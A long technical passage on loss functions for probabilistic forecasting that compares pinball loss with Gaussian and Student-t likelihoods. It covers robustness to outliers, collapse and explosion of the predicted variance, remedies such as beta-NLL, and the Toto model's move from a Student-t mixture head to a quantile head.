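When all the hours share one σ, the loss still grows logarithmically with the size of the spike, because the best σ is the root mean square of the errors and the average NLL at that σ is log σ plus a constant. The spike still pulls the mean, however. The factor 1/σ² downweights the ordinary readings as much as the spike, so the μ that minimises the loss is the plain average of all the readings. The shared σ also grows to cover the spike, which makes the forecast too wide for every ordinary hour.

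### A server with 2% spikes

Suppose demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, but 2% of readings, at unpredictable times, are spikes at 1,000. A spike lies 90 standard deviations above the mean. The mean of all readings is 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 118. The variance is 0.98 × 10² + 0.98 × 0.02 × 900² = 15,974, so the standard deviation is 126. The Gaussian NLL is lowest at this mean and standard deviation.

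A forecaster trained with pinball loss learns the quantiles of the contaminated data. Below the spikes, the contaminated cumulative probability is 0.98 times the clean one, so the contaminated P90 is the clean quantile at level 0.9/0.98 ≈ 0.918.

| | P50 | P90 | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean demand | 100 | 112.8 | 123 |
| Contaminated demand, the target of pinball loss | 100.3 | 113.9 | 1,000 |
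| Gaussian fitted by NLL | 118 | 280 | 412 |
| Student-t fitted by NLL (ν = 3) | 100 | 113.8 | 138 |

The spikes raise the P90 under pinball loss by 1.1 requests per second. They raise the fitted Gaussian's P90 by 167, well above the level of any ordinary hour, and lower its P10 to −44. If the spikes were at 10,000, the P90 under pinball loss would still be 113.9, but the Gaussian's would be 2,074. The forecast that minimizes pinball loss depends on how many readings lie above it, not on how far above they lie.

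The Student-t forecast trained by likelihood on the same contaminated data has nearly the same P90 as the pinball forecast. Its scale rises only from 7.9 on clean data to 8.4, because each spike contributes a gradient of at most 3 with respect to the log of the scale.

### How many outliers can a quantile withstand?

Pinball loss gives a P99 forecast little protection from high outliers. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that, if replaced by arbitrary values, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For a mean or a standard deviation it is effectively zero, since one reading is enough. For high outliers, the breakdown point of the τ-quantile is 1 − τ, which is 50% for the median, 10% for a P90 and 1% for a P99. A P99 therefore withstands high outliers only if they make up less than 1% of the data, and at 2% it falls among the outliers.

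High quantiles also move more before they break down. A small share ε of very high readings raises the τ-quantile by about ετ/f(q), where f(q) is the density of demand at the quantile. For the server, that is 51ε at P90 and 371ε at P99, because ordinary readings are much sparser around the P99. The pinball gradients are similar at the two levels, 0.9 and 0.99, so a bounded gradient doesn't imply equal robustness. The same share of low outliers, such as zeros recorded during an outage, lowers the P90 by only 5.7ε and mainly distorts the P10.

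A Student-t with a fixed ν has a breakdown point that follows from its scale gradient. A reading near the centre pushes the log-scale down with a gradient of at most 1, and a distant outlier pushes it up with a gradient of at most ν. Outliers can therefore push the scale up without limit once their share of the data exceeds 1/(ν + 1), which is 25% for ν = 3. The same limit applies to every quantile computed from the distribution, including the P99. The P99 is this resistant because the model infers it from the bulk of the data and the assumed Student-t shape. In the example, the Student-t's P99 is 138, which is 15 above the clean value.

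These limits apply within each group of similar inputs, and spikes that are rare overall can be common within one group. If all the spikes fell at the same hour of the day, they would make up 48% of that hour's readings. A model that receives the hour as an input would then predict a P90 of 1,000 for that hour, which would be correct if the pattern were real.

Neither loss prevents outliers from distorting the model's inputs. One spike among 512 past readings can raise their standard deviation from 10 to 41. Normalising by that standard deviation shrinks ordinary fluctuations to about a quarter of their usual size. The arcsinh transformation in Toto 2.0 reduces part of this problem by moving a value ten units from the centre to about three units away. The same outlier would also produce a much smaller gradient for a Gaussian head trained on the transformed values.

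### Faulty reading or real demand?

Whether a forecast should be robust to the spikes depends on what caused them. If a broken counter produced them, the clean distribution is the right target. In that case, the pinball P90 is off by 1%, while an operator who relied on the Gaussian P90 would buy more than twice as many servers as needed.

If the spikes are real demand, the server receives 1,000 requests per second in one hour out of fifty. The P90 of 113.9 is still correct, because demand exceeds it in a tenth of hours. But all nine deciles lie between 87 and 114, and they would be the same if the spikes were at 10,000, so a model trained on them gives the operator no information about the event that matters most. The Student-t's P99 of 138 is worse than having no P99, because an operator who relied on it would expect 138 to be enough nearly all the time. Even the inflated Gaussian's P99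 of 412 covers less than half of a spike, and it is more than three times too high if the spikes are faults.

No loss function can distinguish a faulty reading from a real one when the numbers are the same. The operator needs other evidence, such as whether processor load rose at the same moment. The operator can then remove faulty readings before training, which helps under any loss and is essential for a P99 trained with pinball loss when more than 1% of readings are faulty.

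The same ambiguity affects scores calculated on test data. *SHADE* (Weng and Liu, 2026) added Student-t noise with three degrees of freedom to simulated series and compared two versions of a forecaster, one of which kept some extra heavy-tailed spread in its output. The extra spread cut the mean NLL from 20.61 to 1.25, but CRPS only from 0.705 to 0.704. The narrower version had given almost no density to a few extreme outcomes. CRPS's insensitivity to them was appropriate if they were faults, but if they were real, it hid a serious defect that a training loss built from pinball terms would have done little to correct.

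Some outliers are real shocks that are unlikely to recur. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) predicts monthly changes in US unemployment from 130 economic indicators. After the Covid-19 outbreak, forecasts trained with pinball loss remained plausible, while those trained with squared error became erratic. The surge in unemployment was real, but a model dominated by it was worse for the months that followed. The paper shows this in a chart, without an error measure. The chart labels the squared-error model OLS, which suggests that it lacked the penalty on large coefficients that the pinball model had. Without that penalty, the pinball forecasts were also very volatile, so the loss may account for only part of the difference.

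### Experiments with outliers

Many studies compare pinball loss with squared error, which gives little evidence about a likelihood with a learned scale. *FinCast* (2025), a paper on a foundation model for financial series, reports that accuracy fell by 7.62% when squared error replaced a loss combining point and quantile terms. That change removed the predicted distribution from training, and the test did not isolate outliers.

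Pourkamali-Anaraki's experiments compare pinball loss with both likelihoods, though for regression rather than forecasting. The first experiment trained small networks on 1,000 points from a straight line, with noise that grew with the input. A tenth of the points received extra noise with three times the usual standard deviation. The networks then predicted 90% intervals for 100 new points from the same contaminated process.

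In a single run, the Gaussian and Student-t networks' intervals both covered 95% of the outcomes, with average widths of 6.36 and 5.20. The pinball network's intervals were narrower than either and still met the 90% target. If the inputs were spread evenly over their range, the true 90% interval would have an average width of about 4.9, which would make the Gaussian network's intervals roughly 30% too wide. Over 20 repetitions with a larger network, the pinball and Student-t intervals had median widths of about 5. The Student-t network's coverage never fell below 92%, while the pinball network's sometimes fell below 90%.

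The pinball loss's bounded gradients didn't prevent overfitting on two small real datasets, where the pinball network covered too few outcomes. On building energy loads, its median coverage fell from 89.9% to 84.7% as the network grew from 8 to 32 units, while the Student-t network's fell from 89.9% to 88.3%. On a larger dataset of 10,000 students' exam results, the two were close, with pinball coverage between 89.2% and 90.0% across nine network designs.

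The Gaussian network did far worse on the exam data, with average interval widths of up to 199 for a score that runs from 10 to 100. Outliers can't explain this, because a Gaussian fitted to the scores without any inputs could not have a 90% interval wider than 148. Training must have failed to reach the minimum, a problem related to the explosion of predicted variances.

Other experiments keep a likelihood loss and change only the tails of its distribution. *Mask2Cause* (2026) trained the same network with Gaussian and Student-t losses to discover which variables in a simulated system influence which others. With heavy-tailed noise, the Student-t version scored 0.906 and the Gaussian 0.641. With Gaussian noise, the Gaussian version scored higher on that measure and on a second one, where it scored 0.970 and the Student-t 0.539, so a heavy-tailed loss can reduce accuracy when the noise is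 Gaussian. *LakeFM* (2026), a forecasting model for lake ecosystems, had a significantly higher squared error on six unseen lakes when a normal likelihood replaced its Student-t.

Which likelihood is more accurate can depend on how accuracy is measured. In tests on Bayesian neural networks, including one on European electricity data, *Rethinking Likelihood distributions* (2026) found the Student-t generally more robust than the Gaussian, with narrower intervals. But in some cases the Student-t had the lower absolute error and the Gaussian the lower squared error. We would expect this from the gradients, since a Gaussian mean gives extreme readings the same heavy weight that squared error does.

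A likelihood can also avoid inflated intervals without heavy-tailed components. In a Gaussian mixture, one wide component can cover the extremes while the others stay narrow. When Adler and colleagues fitted heads with five Gaussian components to pretrained forecasting models, the calibration error was about as low as for quantile and Student-t heads. Such a head may be harder to train, however. Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) found in *This Time is Different* that extreme outliers in server metrics made Gaussian mixtures numerically unstable, so they used Student-t components instead.

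## Why can the predicted variance collapse or explode under likelihood training?

Although the expected Gaussian NLL is lowest at the true scale, a real network can predict a variance that is too small or too large. Liu and colleagues mention collapse and explosion together when they argue for quantile loss in Moirai 2.0, but these problems have three separate causes. A network can memorise its training readings, one component of a mixture can shrink onto a single value, or training can treat a poor fit as noise and stop improving it.

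### Collapse by memorisation

Up to a constant, the Gaussian NLL of a reading is log σ + r²/(2σ²), where σ is the predicted standard deviation and r is the reading minus the predicted mean. If r is zero, only log σ remains, and it has no lower bound. The gradient with respect to log σ, 1 − r²/σ², is then always 1, so every training step reduces σ further, and each tenfold reduction lowers the loss by log 10, about 2.3. If r is small but not zero, σ shrinks towards |r| instead.

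A network with enough parameters can fit every training reading exactly, including the noise, which leaves no residuals. Each past hour occurred only once, so the training data has no second reading of that hour's demand that would make a predicted scale near zero a poor fit. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, point out that a single observation can't determine a variance unless the mean is known, and the network has to estimate both.

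The scale becomes too small well before the residuals reach zero. When a linear model with p coefficients and one constant scale is fitted to n readings with random inputs and Gaussian noise, the coefficients fit some of the noise, so the variance of the training residuals is about 1 − p/n times the noise variance. The resulting errors in the coefficients increase the variance of the prediction errors on new readings to about 1/(1 − p/n) times the noise variance. The predicted scale, a standard deviation, is therefore about 1 − p/n times what it should be. With ten readings per coefficient, it is 10% too small, and new readings exceed the predicted P90 12.4% of the time instead of 10%. With two readings per coefficient, it is 50% too small, and new readings exceed the P90 26% of the time.

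Neural networks show the same pattern. Detlefsen and colleagues trained one on 500 points from a noisy curve whose true mean and variance they knew. The predicted mean was almost perfect, but the predicted variance was far too low.

A collapsed variance produces very large losses and gradients on readings the network has not memorised. Suppose the predicted scale σ has shrunk to 0.01 on normalised data and a new reading differs from the predicted mean by r = 1. The squared term is 1/(2 × 0.0001) = 5,000, and the total loss is close to that. The gradient on the mean has size r/σ² = 10,000, and the gradient on the log-scale is −9,999.

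Gradients of this size can turn a collapsed scale into an enormous one. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter by the gradient times a learning rate. If the log-scale were updated this way with a rate of 0.001, this one reading would raise it by 10, from −4.6 to 5.4, which is a scale of 220. The return is slow because the gradient, 1 − r²/σ², can't exceed 1, so each later step lowers the log-scale by at most 0.001. Getting back to a scale of 1 takes about 5,400 steps. Gradient clipping prevents a jump this large, as do optimisers such as Adam, which divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. Such an overshoot could explain why the Gaussian network in Pourkamali-Anaraki's experiments gave exam-score intervals wider than the range of scores.

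In many networks, the variance never collapses or explodes. *DiffPTS* (2026), which describes a forecaster with a learned Gaussian variance, argues that the loss balances itself because the squared term grows as the variance approaches zero and pushes it back up. Training never diverged on nine datasets with three random seeds each. The argument holds as long as the residuals don't shrink to zero, which is likely when a model forecasts noisy series many steps ahead. The paper also shows that the loss can become very large when a variance is almost zero. Another forecaster computes its target variance from a short sliding window, and on flat stretches of a series this target falls to as little as 0.0000006. With that target, the Gaussian NLL reached about 11,000 on one set of electricity transformer readings.

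### A mixture component that shrinks onto one value

A mixture head can collapse without memorising anything. Suppose a server is idle half the time, when it reports exactly zero, and otherwise has demand with mean 100 and scale 20. A mixture of two Gaussians with equal weights can centre one component on zero and the other on the busy hours. The density at zero is then at least

w / (σ √(2π))

where w is the weight of the narrow component and σ its scale. This grows without limit as σ shrinks, and the busy hours lose nothing because the wide component covers them. The average loss over all hours is 3.4 when σ is 1, 1.1 when σ is 0.01 and −3.5 when σ is one millionth. A single Gaussian can't exploit the zeros in this way, because a narrow one would have a huge loss on every busy hour.

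The collapsed component partly reflects the data, because demand really is zero half the time and a density can only approximate that with an ever-narrower spike. This harms training because narrowing the spike always lowers the loss, so idle servers can come to dominate the average loss while the computed values drift towards overflow. The loss falls in the same way when a component happens to centre on one ordinary reading, but that spike doesn't reflect any real pattern in demand.

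Kiefer and Wolfowitz described this singularity in 1956, according to *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016). Kiefer proved in 1978 that a well-behaved local optimum also exists, so likelihood can still work if the search finds it. But Biernacki and Chrétien showed in 2003 that when expectation–maximisation, the usual algorithm for fitting mixtures, comes near a degenerate solution, it is drawn to that solution and diverges extremely fast.

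Student-t components have the same singularity. The density formula in *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) shows that a Student-t's height at its centre is a constant divided by its scale. With three degrees of freedom the constant is 0.37, compared with 0.40 for a Gaussian. The heavy tail reduces the penalty for observations far from the centre, but the density at the centre still grows without limit as the scale shrinks to zero. *Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Mixture of von Mises-Fisher Distributions* (2020) describes the problem as common to mixtures of location-scale distributions, which have a centre and a width.

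Because a Student-t penalizes large misses only lightly, it can collapse even without a second component to cover the other readings. The balance of gradients that sets its breakdown point also determines when this happens. If the model can't distinguish idle hours from busy ones, the scale collapses once more than ν/(ν + 1) of the readings are exactly zero, which is 75% for ν = 3. A single Gaussian would stay wide on the same data.

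*Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) measured component collapse in a model that predicts how long people watch a video. With 12 components, 47.88% had collapsed, meaning their predicted scale was below 0.001. Adding a Kullback-Leibler penalty on the variances eliminated the collapse. In forecasting, Cohen and colleagues found that even the Student-t mixture in their Toto model needed a second, robust loss on the point forecast to avoid degenerate solutions.

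### Poor fits that look like noise

The predicted variance can also stay too large. Dividing by σ² in the mean's gradient lets a learned scale absorb outliers, but it also reduces the influence of readings that the network merely fits badly. Detlefsen and colleagues credit Nix and Weigend with observing in 1994 that readings with small variances effectively have higher learning rates.

If the predicted variance has adjusted to the size of the misses, σ² is about r², and the gradient on the mean, r/σ², is about 1/r. A miss of 0.01 then produces a gradient of about 100, and a miss of 1 produces a gradient of about 1. Under squared error, the largest misses produce the largest gradients. NLL therefore trains mostly on the readings that the network already fits well, which improves their fit and shrinks their variance further, while the poorly fitted readings fall further behind.

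*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli et al., 2022) demonstrates this on a very simple problem. ("Heteroscedastic" means the noise level varies with the input.) The data followed the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit after 100,000 updates. The same kind of network trained with NLL had not fitted the curve after 10 million updates. This result held across random seeds.

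Early in training, the NLL network found roughly the best straight line through the data and raised its predicted variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line nearly cancelled, so the net gradient on the mean was small. The network then began to fit the curve from the left, and the predicted variance there shrank. A flat line through this sine has a mean squared error of 0.08, while the noise variance is 0.0001, so a reading in the fitted part can have up to 800 times the weight of one in the unfitted part. Seitzer and colleagues express this weight as an effective probability of sampling each point. In the unfitted region it fell to about 0.00001, compared with 0.001 under uniform sampling. They also tried different optimiser settings in runs of 2 million updates, but none brought the root mean squared error below 0.1, when the best possible value is 0.01.

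The true mean still minimises the expected NLL in this example, so the problem comes from how training proceeds. The network's initial features also contribute because they are too smooth for the fitted line to curve where it should.

The data points that NLL training neglects can be the important ones. In a simulation where an agent pushes an object along a line, the NLL network predicted high variance for the cases with non-trivial physical interactions and barely fitted them. Its test error was 0.0192, compared with 0.0068 for a network trained with squared error. A Student-t network reached 0.0155, so heavier tails helped only a little.

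Wang and colleagues, whose forecaster relies on this weighting, show that it is statistically efficient when the variances are known or consistently estimated. Early in training they are neither, so the weighting can be a fault. A large predicted variance may then only mean that the network has not learned the pattern yet.

The fault also seems to be less common than the sinusoid example suggests. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) generally did not observe it when they trained networks on molecules, face photographs and tabular data until the mean had converged. They suspect that earlier studies used validation NLL to stop training or choose settings before the mean was accurate. That can't explain the failure on the sinusoid, which the network still had not fitted after 10 million updates, but it may explain some of the poor results on real data.

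### Floors and penalties

The simplest protection is to set a floor, or minimum allowed value, for the predicted scale. *Robust Mixture Regressions and EM Algorithms via the Log-Truncated Likelihood* (2026) calls this a standard safeguard against the mixture singularity. A floor gives the loss a lower bound and caps the gradients. On normalised data, an error of 1 can produce a gradient on the mean of at most 100 with a floor of 0.1, but up to 10,000 with a floor of 0.01. Seitzer and colleagues note that without a floor, training may never converge when parts of the data are nearly noiseless.

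A variance floor doesn't make the variance correct, because a network that memorises its data predicts the floor. A high floor makes forecasts too wide for predictable series, and a very low one only prevents numerical errors. DiffPTS uses a floor of 0.00000001, at which a forecast error of 1 would still give a loss of about 50 million.

Another approach is regularisation, which adds a penalty on complexity to the loss. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, treat the mean and the precision (the inverse of the variance) as smooth functions and penalise how sharply each one varies. They prove that the loss has no finite minimum unless both functions are penalised. If only the precision is penalised, the mean can pass through all the data while the precision rises by the same amount everywhere, which leaves the penalty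 unchanged. If only the mean is penalised, it can still match the data over a short stretch with a finite penalty, and the precision can grow without limit there.

Penalties on both functions are necessary but not quite sufficient. The proof that a solution exists also assumes an upper limit on the precision, which amounts to a variance floor. In experiments on synthetic data, standard benchmarks and climate simulations, weak penalties let the mean fit the noise, while strong penalties on the mean flattened it, so the variance had to account for the real pattern. Good solutions occupied a fairly narrow region between these extremes, and some of the boundaries were sharp. Wong-Toi and colleagues reduce the search for the two penalty strengths to one dimension, but it still takes a lot of compute for a large model.

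An earlier study, *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023), also found that separate penalties on the mean and variance often did much better than equal ones. The best variance penalty was similar to the best mean penalty or about ten times as large, and never smaller. A warm-up, which trains only the mean at first, often helped a lot when the penalties were equal. The training schedule mattered much less with separate penalties.

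### Changing the gradients

Seitzer and colleagues proposed a modified loss, β-NLL, to stop the neglect of poorly fitted readings:

L_β = ⌊σ^{2β}⌋ ( ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) )

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mark a stop-gradient, so training treats the factor inside as a constant. The gradient on the mean then has size |r|/σ^{2−2β}. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and setting it to 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. At the recommended value of 0.5, each reading's weight is 1/σ instead of 1/σ², which reduces the 800-fold imbalance on the sinusoid to about 28-fold.

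With β = 0.5, the networks fitted the sinusoid without difficulty. In the object-pushing simulation, the test error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064, slightly below the error from training with squared error. On 12 standard regression datasets, β-NLL was more accurate than NLL in most cases, with a likelihood as good or better. But its error on a small yacht dataset was 2.35, compared with 1.22 for NLL, and Student-t networks generally had better likelihoods. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) trains a time series forecasting model using β-NLL with β = 0.5, after an earlier version trained with squared error produced forecasts that stayed near the average level of the signal.

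β-NLL doesn't prevent memorisation. When the residual is zero, the gradient still pushes the variance down, only more gently as it shrinks. Nor does β = 0.5 fully remove the neglect. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, trained networks on 500 points, of which two lay far from the rest. The ordinary NLL network missed one of the isolated points badly and raised its variance there instead of correcting the mean. The β = 0.5 network had a milder version of the same problem, and the β = 1 network did not have it.

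Their method, faithful heteroscedastic regression, makes two changes. It multiplies the gradient on the mean by the predicted variance, which cancels the division by σ² and leaves the gradient of squared error. It also stops the variance's gradient from reaching any layers that the mean and variance share. The mean then receives the same updates as in a network with no variance output, so adding the variance can't make it less accurate. On each of 11 standard datasets, this method had the lowest error or was statistically tied for it, while ordinary NLL did so on only one. On naval propulsion data, the NLL network's error was 0.533 standard deviations of the target, compared with 0.025 for the faithful network.

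The guarantee covers only the mean. On a small dataset of Boston house prices, the faithful network's NLL on held-out data was 17.4, compared with 0.97 for a network with a fixed scale of 1, so some of its predicted variances must have been far too small. Jordahn and colleagues also warn that layers trained only for the mean may discard information needed to predict the variance. For example, if two kinds of day have the same average demand but demand varies more on one, training a network to predict only the average does not require the network to distinguish them.

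### Fitting the variance on held-out data

These changes to the loss don't remove the cause of collapse by memorisation, which is that the variance is fitted to residuals the mean has already shrunk. Residuals on held-out data are a realistic size because the mean wasn't fitted to that data. In one of their 1994 papers, Nix and Weigend froze a trained mean network, fitted a variance network on held-out data with the Gaussian NLL, and then trained both together.

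In 2019, Detlefsen and colleagues separated the two tasks in another way, by alternating updates to the mean with updates to the variance. They also built training batches from neighbouring points, so that each variance estimate drew on several readings, and replaced the Gaussian with a Student-t. The combined method had the best likelihood on 10 of 13 datasets. In tests of the individual changes, the neighbouring batches and the Student-t helped most. Alternating the updates can't by itself prevent memorisation if both use the same training data, because the residuals are still too small once the mean has fitted the noise.

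To measure how much held-out data matters for modern networks, Jordahn and colleagues trained networks to predict the mean and variance together, using several losses including NLL, β-NLL and the faithful method. They then multiplied all of a network's predicted variances by one constant fitted on held-out data. For one electronic energy of small molecules, this rescaling reduced the NLL network's test loss from 281 to −1.94. The original variances were far too small, but they often still ranked the molecules correctly by uncertainty. Rescaling changed little on the two tabular datasets, probably because training had stopped before the networks could memorise the data.

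Their own method leaves a trained mean network unchanged and uses held-out data alone to fit a small linear variance model to the internal outputs of each layer. It then averages the resulting Gaussians, which all share the same mean. Using every layer reduces the risk that the last layer has discarded information needed to predict the variance. The method had the lowest test NLL on 10 of 13 prediction targets. For one molecular energy it scored −3.46, compared with −2.98 for the best jointly trained network after rescaling. With 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, it still beat the jointly trained networks. On a chemistry model already trained on 100 million molecules, it lowered the NLL from 0.29 with a constant variance to −1.36.

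The method did worse than β-NLL on California house prices, with an NLL of 0.52 compared with 0.43. The averaged Gaussians have heavy tails, and their 90% intervals covered 94.3% of outcomes. The method does not improve a poor mean. If an idle server also reports zeros in the held-out period, the residual is still zero and the loss still has no lower bound. The experiments did not include time series, where the held-out data should come from after the training period, when demand may have changed.

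### Are quantile heads immune?

A quantile head has no scale parameter, but it can still memorise the training data. If all nine predicted deciles equal the observed value at every training reading, the predicted interval has no width. This forecast is as overconfident as a collapsed Gaussian, but it affects training much less. The table compares collapsed forecasts when a new reading is one unit from the predicted value.

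| Collapsed forecast | Further gain from an exact fit | Loss on the new reading | Pull on the forecast value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, scale 0.01 | 2.3 per tenfold cut in scale | about 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Student-t (ν = 3), scale 0.01 | 2.3 per tenfold cut in scale | 12.6 | 4 |
| Nine deciles on one value | none, as the loss is already zero | 0.5 on average | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Pinball loss also avoids the other two faults. Several quantiles can equal exactly zero, with no loss on the idle server's zero readings. The gradient doesn't depend on the forecast's width, so a wide forecast doesn't weaken the correction from a badly fitted reading. The claim that quantile loss trains more stably is therefore well founded when the comparison is with a Gaussian or a mixture without safeguards. In the Student-t row, a heavy tail removes most of the explosion, but the pull can still reach 115 for a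 reading about 0.02 away.

Stable training doesn't guarantee honest quantiles. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, prove that quantile regression tends to set high quantiles too low even when the model has the correct form. For a linear model with d inputs and n readings, where d/n is small, a forecast at level τ covers a fraction of about

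τ − (τ − ½) d/n

of new outcomes. With ten readings per input, a P90 covers about 86%. The Gaussian linear model described earlier, at the same ratio, covers 87.6%, so pinball loss is slightly worse here.

The bias arises because outcomes are denser below the P90 than above it, so a forecast that is too low loses more coverage than one that is too high by the same amount gains. Suppose demand is Gaussian with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and estimation error makes the P90 forecast 10 too high for half of the inputs and 10 too low for the other half. Coverage rises to 96% in the first case and falls to 78% in the second, for an average of 87%.

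Bai and colleagues also trained P90 networks on six real datasets. Linear models covered between 88.6% and 90.1% of test outcomes, networks with 64 units per layer between 76% and 89%, and networks with 512 units per layer between 63% and 88%. Coverage was lowest on a dataset with only 1,599 training examples. For linear models with many more inputs than readings and symmetric noise, Bai and colleagues prove that gradient descent leads to a forecast that covers about half of new outcomes at any quantile level, which makes the P90 and the P10 equally useless. The pinball networks in Pourkamali-Anaraki's experiments also lost coverage as they grew, but less severely.

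These datasets are small, and large forecasting models train on far more readings. That may be why Adler and colleagues found no consistent overconfidence in the deciles of pretrained models with quantile heads. The risk returns when an operator adapts such a model to a few weeks of data from one service.

Conformal prediction also uses held-out data to correct the forecast. The operator measures how far the held-out outcomes exceeded the forecast P90, then shifts the forecast until it covers 90% of them. The same procedure can build intervals around a point forecast. In tests by Jordahn and colleagues, such intervals covered 89.9% of outcomes against a target of 90%. The coverage guarantee requires that the held-out and future outcomes be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Demand that grows or changes its daily pattern violates this condition, so the operator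 has to keep updating the correction.

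## What happened when forecasting models switched from likelihood to quantile loss?

Datadog and Salesforce each released a time series foundation model with a mixture head, then replaced it with a nine-quantile head in the next version. Accuracy improved both times, but both companies also changed their data, architecture and decoding, and only Salesforce measured the effect of the new loss separately. Two smaller studies held more constant. One found quantile heads no better calibrated than Student-t or mixture heads. The other found that a mixture beat a single Gaussian, but did not test quantile heads.

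### Toto 1.0 and the loss added to likelihood

The first Toto model had 151 million parameters and forecast server metrics such as processor load, request rates and error counts. After Gaussian mixtures proved unstable on these data, Cohen and colleagues chose a mixture of 24 Student-t distributions at every time step. Each component needs a weight, a centre, a scale and degrees of freedom, so the model outputs 96 numbers per step.

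Student-t components tolerate outliers, but they can still become extremely narrow around a repeated value, and server metrics repeat values often. In BOOM, the benchmark that Datadog built from its own metrics, series stay constant for longer stretches than in GIFT-Eval, Salesforce's benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks from energy, retail, weather and other fields. Toto's minimum for the scale parameter was machine epsilon, about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic, which does little more than prevent division by zero.

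Cohen and colleagues therefore trained on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = 0.57 × NLL + 0.43 × log(½ (r/δ)² + 1)

Here r is the outcome minus the mean of the mixture, and δ is 0.1. The second term, the Cauchy loss, equals the NLL of a Cauchy distribution with a fixed scale of 0.14, up to a constant. Because that scale is fixed, the network can't reduce the term by narrowing its forecast, and a wide forecast doesn't weaken the correction to the mean. The term's gradient with respect to the mean has size 2r/(2δ² + r²), which peaks at 7.1 for a miss of 0.14, then falls to 2.0 for a miss of 1 and 0.2 for a miss of 10, so outliers have little effect.

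The added term discourages degenerate solutions but can't exclude them, because it never falls below zero, while the NLL still falls without limit as a component narrows onto a repeated value. Cohen and colleagues only conjecture that the term steers the mixture away from these solutions. They chose its weight of 0.57 through an automated search from 0.05 to 1, a range that included pure likelihood. The search minimized the absolute error of multi-step forecasts, so 0.57 is the best mix for point accuracy but not necessarily for stability.

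They also ran an ablation, removing or replacing one component of the model at a time. They trained each variant for 75,000 steps and recorded its lowest NLL on held-out server metrics. The NLL was 11.1% higher without the Cauchy loss and 27.2% higher with a single Student-t in place of the mixture.

In Toto's Cauchy loss comparison, the variant trained on NLL alone had a worse NLL than the variant that added the Cauchy loss. If both had reached the minimum of their training loss, the NLL-only variant should have had the better NLL. Likelihood training apparently had trouble reaching its minimum on these data. This is the closest any published Toto result comes to measuring training stability.

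The percentages mean little, because NLL has no natural zero. A rise from 1.00 to 1.11 is 11%, but if the same data were in units a tenth as large, the NLL would rise from 3.30 to 3.41, or 3%. The order of the variants doesn't depend on the units. The ablation had no variant with a Gaussian mixture or a quantile head, so we can't tell from it how much worse either alternative would have performed.

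### Toto 2.0 and the move to quantiles

Toto 2.0, released in June 2026, is a family of five models with between 4 million and 2.5 billion parameters. Khwaja and colleagues write that the Student-t mixture had worked well at the size of Toto 1.0 but failed as they trained larger models on broader data. It became numerically unstable when the network's internal values were large, and it diverged when predictions approached zero. They attribute these failures to the variance term in the density's normalisation, which also lets a component's density grow without limit as its scale shrinks.

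The new head outputs the nine deciles and trains only on their average pinball loss. At inference, Toto 2.0 sorts the nine values so that the quantiles can't cross. The output head was one of many changes.

| | Toto 1.0 | Toto 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per time step | 24 Student-t components | 9 quantiles |
| Loss | NLL plus Cauchy loss | Pinball loss |
| Optimiser | AdamW | NorMuon for most weights, AdamW for the rest |
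| Input scaling | Running mean and deviation | The same, plus an arcsinh transformation |
| Time steps per input patch | 64 | 32 |
| Long forecasts | One patch after another | All patches at once |
| Training data | 2.36 trillion points | 3.40 or 5.04 trillion points |
| Synthetic share of the data | about 33% | 57.5% |
| Public datasets in pretraining | Yes | No |

The new family is clearly better. On BOOM, the 22-million-parameter model had an average CRPS rank of 5.53, against 6.94 for Toto 1.0, which is seven times as large. On GIFT-Eval, the ranks were 26.8 and 35.1. But no published test isolates how much of this improvement came from the quantile head. Khwaja and colleagues tuned a 10-million-parameter model in four rounds, covering the architecture, the data mixture, the optimiser settings and the learning-rate schedule, but none compared output heads.

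The case for the switch is therefore practical, because the team could not get the old head to train reliably at the sizes it wanted, while the new head trained at up to 2.5 billion parameters. This is useful first-hand evidence about one mixture with almost no floor on its scale, but it doesn't rule out a likelihood head with safeguards that other researchers have proposed, such as a higher floor or a modified gradient.

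### Gradients that give direction but not size

Khwaja and colleagues argue that quantile loss makes AdamW, the optimiser used for Toto 1.0 and most other large networks, less effective because the gradient doesn't depend on the size of the forecast error.

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight in the network, one of the gradient and one of its square. At each step it moves the weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second, times the learning rate. If a weight's recent gradients have mean a and standard deviation s, the step is roughly proportional to

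a / √(a² + s²)

The magnitude of this ratio is close to 1 when the gradients agree and close to 0 when noise dominates them. Khwaja and colleagues, drawing on a 2020 analysis by Lukas Balles and Philipp Hennig, conclude that under pinball loss AdamW sets its step sizes using only the relative noise, which narrows the range over which it can adapt.

The argument holds exactly for a single reading but is weaker for a batch. Over many readings that share a forecast, the average gradient is F − τ, where F is the share of readings below the forecast. For a P90, it is −0.4 when half the readings lie below and −0.01 when 89% do, so it indicates how far the forecast is from its target. The average loses this information only when every reading is on the same side of the forecast. A P90 below all the readings gets a gradient of −0.9 whether it is 5 units too low or 500. AdamW also ignores the overall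 size of the gradient under any loss, since multiplying a and s by ten leaves their ratio unchanged. It would therefore have discarded some of the information that pinball loss leaves out.

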